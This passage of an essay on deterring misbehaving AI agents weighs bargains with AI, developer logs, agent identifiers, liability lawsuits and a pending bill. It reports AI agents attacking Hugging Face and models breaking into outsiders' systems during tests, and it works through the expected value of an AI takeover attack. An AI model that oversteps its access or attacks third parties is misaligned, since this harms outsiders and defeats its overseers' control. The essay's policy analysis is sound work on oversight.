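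The promise therefore has to be believable, but a later parliament could repeal the law. Rights would also let AI systems build up wealth and influence, which could make a later attack more likely to succeed. In the example, raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% makes the attack worth 120, which is more than 20 years of peace would be worth. A system able to seize everything might also no longer need to trade.

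The proposal also assumes that agents have lasting aims and that each account has a clear owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that would end within days, so a bank account would have been of little use to them, and it isn't obvious which of a thousand copies should own it. Smaller bargains may be more practical. For instance, a developer could give agents an easy way to report misconduct and credit them for using it. Some of the agents in July considered reporting what they had found but saw no way to do it, or decided it wasn't their task.

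### Deterring the people responsible

Companies and their managers are easier to threaten than AI agents, because they have money, reputations and careers to lose. To hold them responsible, somebody has to trace an agent's actions back to them.

Developers' own logs can make this possible. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. But logs are useful only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. A fourth was in transcripts it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

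In both investigations, the company under scrutiny supplied the records, just as laboratories under suspicion supplied the FBI with their own anthrax samples. METR wants independent investigators to determine which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that such a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

A victim without access to the logs may not know which company to ask. An agent identifier would help by giving each agent a credential that can be traced to its operator, like a number plate. The credential would have to be hard to forge. The agents on the July message board chose their own names, had trouble with impersonation and eventually invented a way to sign their messages. Someone running a freely available model on their own computers could leave the identifier off, but websites could refuse to deal with agents that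 lack one.

California is testing whether the courts can punish a developer. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The suit threatens punishment for carelessness, since nobody claims that OpenAI wanted the attack. Suppose better containment costs a company $10 million a year and removes a 5% yearly chance of a break-in, and courts would hold the company liable for half of such break-ins. Liability alone makes the spending worthwhile only if damages exceed $400 million.

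The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company could not escape liability by showing that it never told an agent to attack. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could raise the chance of detection. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

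Liability has two weaknesses here. A company can lose no more than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for only a twentieth of it. Fear of a lawsuit may also encourage secrecy. OpenAI let outside investigators study the July attack, but another company might refuse if it expected their report to become evidence against it.

Threats between governments over AI are a separate matter. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threats are aimed at the governments that build or permit the projects, so they could work even if no AI agent ever responded to a threat.
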